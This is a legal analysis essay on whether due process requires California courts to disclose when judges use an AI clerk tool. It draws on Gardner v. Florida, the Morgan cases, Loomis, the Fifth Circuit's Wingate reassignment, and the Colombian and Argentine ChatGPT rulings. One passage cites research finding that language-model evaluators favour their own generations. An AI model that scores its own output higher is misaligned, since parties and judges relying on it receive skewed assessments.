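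The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from depriving anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. At its core, due process means notice and a fair chance to be heard by an impartial judge. A court rule can't narrow this guarantee, so a judge could comply fully with California's disclosure provisions and still violate the Constitution. A court that ignores its own AI policy also doesn't necessarily violate anyone's constitutional rights.

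### The closest American cases

The most important ruling so far came in the Mississippi lawsuit in which Judge Henry Wingate's law clerk used Perplexity on a draft order. Even the corrected version of that order cited a case that doesn't exist. On 22 October 2026, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit threw out an injunction Wingate later granted and sent the case to a different judge. The appeals judges found "extraordinarily grave errors" (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*).

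The appeals judges acted because of the errors, not because Wingate had kept quiet about the use of AI. Neither Robinson nor Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, reports that the court ruled on due process or created a new duty to disclose. One of the three judges joined only the final paragraph, which ordered the result. The decision doesn't bind California's courts.

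At the hearing, one judge asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed Wingate's decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. A defendant who discovered an AI memo would want to ask the same question. But the Mississippi officials could raise the issue only because the errors were in an order they could read.

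Other American judges have disclosed their use of AI voluntarily, so their cases give higher courts no question of secrecy to decide. In *Ross v. United States* (2025), a woman appealed her animal cruelty conviction for leaving her dog in a car on a 98-degree day. LawNext's *Should Courts Use ChatGPT?* (2025) describes how both the majority and the dissent at the District of Columbia's highest court discussed the answers they got from ChatGPT. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, has written about consulting AI tools in a criminal sentencing case, according to Browning (2025).

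### A report the defendant had not seen

The best precedent for a right to know is a death penalty case. In January 1974, a Florida jury convicted a man named Gardner of murdering his wife and recommended a life sentence. The trial judge ordered a background report from the state's parole commission. Two days after the commission finished it, the judge sentenced Gardner to death, relying partly on the report even though Gardner's lawyers had received only some of it.

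In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court vacated Gardner's death sentence. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that Florida had denied him due process by sentencing him partly on "information which he had no opportunity to deny or explain".

Florida had argued that disclosure would cause delay and that judges could be trusted to use secret information responsibly. A court might defend a secret AI memo with the same arguments. Stevens answered that a judge could avoid delay by ignoring a disputed claim, and that a claim too important to ignore was worth the time to check. He added that trusting the judge alone wrongly assumed that a defence lawyer had nothing to contribute.

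However, only four of the nine justices in *Gardner* supported the due process reasoning. Two joined Stevens's opinion, and William Brennan agreed with that part of it. Stevens also relied heavily on the unique severity of the death penalty, so the case would help most with the death penalty petitions that Riverside's executives suggested to Learned Hand, although Gardner himself was challenging his original sentencing, not a later ruling on a petition.

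The facts in the memo matter even more than the type of case. Suppose an AI memo in the hypothetical drug case included an earlier arrest of the driver for selling drugs, which the software had made up or taken from another file. If the judge relied on the arrest, the driver would be in much the same position as Gardner. If the memo only summarised the motion, the opposition and the police report, the driver's lawyer would already have had a chance to answer every fact in it.

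### "The one who decides must hear"

A defendant whose judge saw no secret facts could argue instead that the judge never really considered the case. This argument goes back to the 1930s, when the Secretary of Agriculture issued an order capping the fees that agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge. The agents alleged that he had signed it without hearing or reading the evidence, relying on what his staff told him.

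In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that if this was true, the agents had not received the full hearing the law required. "The one who decides must hear," Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote. Staff could still take the evidence, sift it and analyse it, as long as the Secretary then considered it himself.

By that standard, a judge does nothing wrong by reading an AI memo along with the main filings, but may well do wrong by signing a draft denial of a prisoner's petition after reading only the draft. The same would be true if a research attorney had written the draft, so this is an argument against judges not reading the file more than against AI.

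The stockyard dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1938, and the second decision may be more useful to a defendant because it involved a secret draft. After talking privately with the government lawyers prosecuting the case, the Secretary had adopted findings they prepared. The agents had never seen the proposed findings and couldn't respond to them, so the justices set the order aside. However, that draft came from the agents' opponents, while Learned Hand works for the court.

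### The defendant who knew about the software

*State v. Loomis* (2016) is the best-known American decision on a judge's use of commercial software in a criminal case. A Wisconsin judge had sentenced Eric Loomis after reading a report that included scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores properly because the program's maker kept its method secret.

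The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider the scores but not to use them to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long. It also required written warnings in the report, including that nobody outside the company could see how the program weighed each factor, and that some studies had questioned how it classified minority offenders.

*Loomis* is better authority for using software openly than for using it secretly, although a court that wanted to use an AI clerk could cite it as proof that due process tolerates secret software. The Wisconsin justices distinguished *Gardner* because Loomis had the same report as the judge and could check the information about himself. A California defendant who never hears about an AI memo can't do that. The comparison isn't perfect, since a risk score is new information about a defendant and a legal memo may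 contain none.

### Why a court might say no

American judges have never had to show the parties their clerks' memos. A court would probably start from this tradition and ask why software should be treated differently.

The stockyard agents' dispute established that the person who decides must consider the evidence, but also that the losing side usually can't ask whether he did. After the 1938 ruling, a trial court let lawyers question the Secretary about how much of the record he had studied and what he had discussed with his staff. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court said the trial court should never have allowed this, because lawyers couldn't question a judge that way and officials like the Secretary deserved the same respect.

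California law also presumes that officials have performed their duties properly. A defendant can't overcome that presumption just by pointing out that the judge was busy and had access to an AI tool.

The last major argument is that a losing party can appeal. A higher court can fix a ruling that gets the facts or the law wrong, no matter who wrote the first draft, and if the ruling is right, the draft has done no harm. This argument works much better for legal questions than for findings about a police officer's testimony, and it relies on a prisoner without a lawyer being able to recognise the mistake.

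The result could also depend on which test a court applied. In *Medina v. California* (1992), the Supreme Court said that a state's rules of criminal procedure violate due process only if they offend a fundamental principle of justice, with historical practice as the main guide. That favours the courts, because private memos are an old practice. In many civil and administrative cases, courts instead use the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which weighs the person's interest, the risk of a mistake, the value of an extra safeguard and the burden on the government. A defendant would do better under that test, since liberty is at stake and a one-line notice would be almost no burden.

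Prisoners have a weaker claim to notice than people awaiting trial. In *District Attorney's Office v. Osborne* (2009), the Supreme Court held that states have more freedom to design procedures for people already convicted, and that federal courts should step in only if those procedures are fundamentally inadequate. But notice would probably make the most difference to prisoners' petitions, where the judge may never hear from a lawyer for the prisoner.

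### How far the law clerk comparison goes

The comparison to human clerks is the main obstacle to a right to know, but it does not cover everything software might do. Human clerks can't privately bring new facts into a case. In *Kennedy v. Great Atlantic & Pacific Tea Co.* (1977), a judge's law clerk visited the supermarket where the plaintiff had slipped and then testified about the puddles. The Fifth Circuit ordered a new trial.

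Language models can introduce facts from outside the record even when no one leaves the office to investigate. According to Robinson, the Mississippi order stated that three universities had already cancelled diversity programs because of the new law, although nothing in the record supported this. Learned Hand's links to the case file should make such errors much rarer but can't rule them out. When an AI memo contains a false or outside fact, the judge has received something that even a human clerk should not have provided, so *Gardner* is the better comparison.

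Courts also have conflict-of-interest rules for clerks. In 2023, California's Committee on Judicial Ethics Opinions, which advises judges, said that appeals court justices must keep a staff attorney off a case if the attorney's earlier work on it would disqualify a justice who had done the same work, according to the committee's *Past News and Announcements by Year*.

There is no similar rule for language models, though a party and the court could easily use the same one. A prosecutor might use an OpenAI model to write an opposition to a motion, and Learned Hand might then use that model to assess it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models tended to score their own summaries higher than those written by people or other models, even when human raters saw no difference in quality. Nobody seems to have tested this with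 legal briefs and draft rulings, but a defendant can't raise the question without knowing that the court used the tool.

The judge who signs the ruling is responsible for it in either case. But Kralik points out that one software mistake can reach many courtrooms. To remedy it, someone would have to find every ruling it affected.

The United States has already dealt with a mistake repeated on that scale. Annie Dookhan, a chemist at a Massachusetts drug laboratory, faked test results for years, and in 2017 the state's highest court dismissed more than 21,000 drug cases that had relied on her work. Lawyers could find those cases because the laboratory had recorded which samples she handled. Courts couldn't find the defendants affected by a similar mistake in AI drafts unless they recorded which rulings began as those drafts.

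An AI memo that recommends denying a motion can be compared to a clerk's memo, but it also looks much like a federal magistrate judge's report. Magistrate judges often hear the witnesses on a motion to suppress and write a report recommending a result, and a district judge then decides the motion. In *United States v. Raddatz* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the district judge doesn't have to hear the witnesses again. Unlike the AI memo, the magistrate judge's report goes to the parties, who have time to object.

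In the United States Tax Court, a junior judge would hear the witnesses and write a report, then revise it in private with a senior judge, and the parties saw only the final version. In *Ballard v. Commissioner* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the Tax Court's own rules did not let it hide the original report from the appeal courts, so the justices didn't need to decide whether due process required disclosure. When the original came out, it had cleared the taxpayers of fraud, while the published decision had found them liable. That report matters far more than any software's draft, because the junior judge had seen the witnesses, but the case shows that a first version can reveal a change in the outcome.

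A court would probably accept the clerk comparison for a memo that summarises the arguments, organises the record and checks citations. It should reject the comparison if the memo contains facts from outside the record. A memo that recommends a result based only on the record is the hardest to classify, but most courts would probably let judges keep it private because human clerks routinely make recommendations.

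### What the ethics code requires

California judges must also follow the California Supreme Court's *California Code of Judicial Ethics*, which is stricter than the disclosure rules in some ways. Canon 2A requires them to act in a way that promotes public confidence in their integrity and impartiality. Canon 3B(7) protects the parties' right to be heard. It bars judges from investigating facts on their own, including electronically, and generally from communicating privately about a case.

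The canon lets judges consult court employees, including research attorneys, but judges must make reasonable efforts to avoid receiving facts from outside the record. They also "shall not abrogate the responsibility personally to decide the matter".

The state's AI task force had these canons in mind when it said that the ethics code probably stops judges from having AI decide issues or write opinions. The Judicial Council of California's report shows that the task force thought few people would object to a ban on using ChatGPT to draft an opinion, but was less sure about using AI to research and outline legal arguments. Learned Hand's draft tentative rulings fall somewhere between the two. Read literally, the task force's view would rule out one of the tool's main functions in live cases. But research attorneys also write draft rulings, and the code allows judges to consult them. The task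 force was probably most concerned about judges who adopt a draft without deciding the case for themselves.

The code raises a second problem that the courts don't seem to have addressed publicly. Its list of court personnel includes only people who work for the court, not software from a private company. An official comment says judges must not consult outside legal experts unless the parties are present. A program that reads both briefs and recommends a winner acts much more like an expert than a legal database does, and nobody thinks a judge breaks this rule by searching a database. *AI & the courts*, guidance from the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), raises the related concern that relying on information from AI could violate the ban on independent investigation.

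California's judicial ethics committee, CJEO, could settle these questions, but its *Formal Opinions* listed nothing about AI as of September 2026. A 2021 opinion on judges who look up information in their court's electronic case management system could become relevant. Learned Hand can take files from such systems, and a document from the wrong case would give the judge facts from outside the record.

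Other places have been quicker to address judges' use of AI. Michigan and West Virginia issued the first ethics opinions on it in 2023, according to Gray (2024). Guidance from the Pennsylvania Courts (2025) treats following the court's AI policy as an ethical duty in itself. Quebec's courts went further in 2026, after a newspaper reported that a judge's decision cited fake cases. According to *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026), judges there may use AI to correct or translate their own writing but not to assess evidence, reason about the law or draft the reasons for a decision. Quebec judges therefore could not use Learned Hand's draft rulings.

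A judge who breaks the ethics code can be disciplined, but the violation doesn't automatically give the defendant a new hearing. A defence lawyer could still cite the code as evidence of what a fair hearing requires.

### Rulings in Colombia and Argentina

Two Latin American courts have ruled on whether a judge's use of ChatGPT violated due process. They reached opposite conclusions, largely because of when and how the judges had used it.

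Colombia's Constitutional Court considered the question in decision T-323 of 2024, the case about an autistic child's medical fees. It found no violation, because the judge in Cartagena had reached and explained the decision before consulting ChatGPT. But the court thought the risk serious enough to order the body that administers Colombia's judiciary to write guidelines on AI, which that body adopted in December 2024.

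An AI clerk that gives the judge a draft ruling at the start would reverse the order of events. A judge who first formed a view and then asked the software to check it would be in a much stronger position under the Colombian court's reasoning.

In the Argentine case, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1257*, appeal judges in the province of Chubut annulled a robbery conviction from June 2025 after finding that Judge Carlos Rogelio Richeri had used ChatGPT to draft part of the ruling without saying so. A phrase copied from the chatbot's reply had revealed this. The appeal judges thought that handing over the task of judging would violate the defendant's right to a lawful judge. They also objected that Richeri had kept no record of what he asked, which "prevents tracing the judge's reasoning", the database reports. They sent the case to another judge.

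Neither decision binds a California court, and both come from countries with different legal traditions. But the Argentine judges' point about records applies anywhere. Judges can usually assume that a written ruling reflects the reasoning of the person who signed it, but they have less reason to if software may have produced the explanation.

### How would a defendant find out?

A defendant who never hears about an AI draft can't challenge it, and California's procedures make it hard to investigate a suspicion. An appeal court normally considers only the trial court's record, which wouldn't include an internal memo. A prisoner can use a habeas petition to raise facts from outside the record, but must state those facts in the petition. The prisoner generally can't force anyone to hand over evidence until a judge has found the petition strong enough to issue an order to show cause, so the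 prisoner generally needs to know about the draft before getting evidence of it. The public records rule probably wouldn't help either.

So far, judges' use of AI has mostly come to light through careless mistakes or because they chose to talk about it. Careful use is harder to detect, and suspicion alone can be unfair. In February 2026, Judge Edith Jones of the Fifth Circuit suggested in a footnote that Xavier Rodriguez, the Texas judge who speaks openly about drafting with AI, might have used it improperly in an election case. The article she cited did not support that suggestion, according to Zeller's *5th Circuit Footnote Insinuates Dist. Court Judge Rodriguez Improperly Used AI*. A record of what the software did would protect careful judges as well as defendants.

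What a defendant could do with the information would depend on when it arrived.

| When the defendant finds out | What the defendant could request | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Before the ruling | A copy of the draft, and time to respond | No rule requires the judge to agree |
| Soon after the ruling | A new decision, or a different judge | Using AI doesn't by itself make a judge biased |
| During an appeal | Reversal or a new hearing | The draft probably isn't in the record |
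| After the appeal, from prison | A habeas petition | The prisoner must already have specific facts |

Proving that the judge used AI would not be enough to win. If the secrecy violated the federal Constitution, *Chapman v. California* (1967) would usually require the state to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the secrecy made no difference. If it violated only state rules, the defendant would normally have to show a reasonable probability of a better result without the error. Since nobody can question the judge about how the draft affected the decision, many cases would depend on which side had the burden of proof.

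A racially biased draft might not violate the Racial Justice Act either. The Act doesn't cover bias by software, so a defendant would probably have to show that the judge adopted the biased passage.

In cases that followed *Gardner*, Florida's highest court ordered trial judges to state whether they had relied on information unknown to the defendant, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Alford v. Florida* (1978). A California appeal court could deal with secret drafts similarly, by asking the judge whether software had drafted a memo or ruling and whether the draft contained any fact from outside the record. The judge could answer without handing over private notes or explaining how they reached the decision.

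This method relies on judges' honesty and memory. Alford's judge said he had not considered any undisclosed information, but there were signs that he knew some of the report's contents. A dissenting Florida justice, Joseph Hatchett, argued that a judge can't disregard such material without first letting the defendant respond, according to the U.S. Supreme Court. In *Funchess v. State*, the trial judge confirmed having had a confidential report only after a second request. The Florida Supreme Court then vacated the death sentence and ordered a new sentencing at which both sides could contest what the report contained.

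For an AI draft, the fairest remedy would often be a new decision by a judge who had not read it, after the defendant had seen the draft and had a chance to answer it. Sending the draft to an appeal court would not be enough if it had given the judge false facts. Florida proposed a similar remedy in *Gardner*, asking to add the secret report to the record so that the state supreme court could review it. The U.S. Supreme Court refused because the trial judge might have chosen a life sentence after hearing Gardner's lawyer respond to the report.
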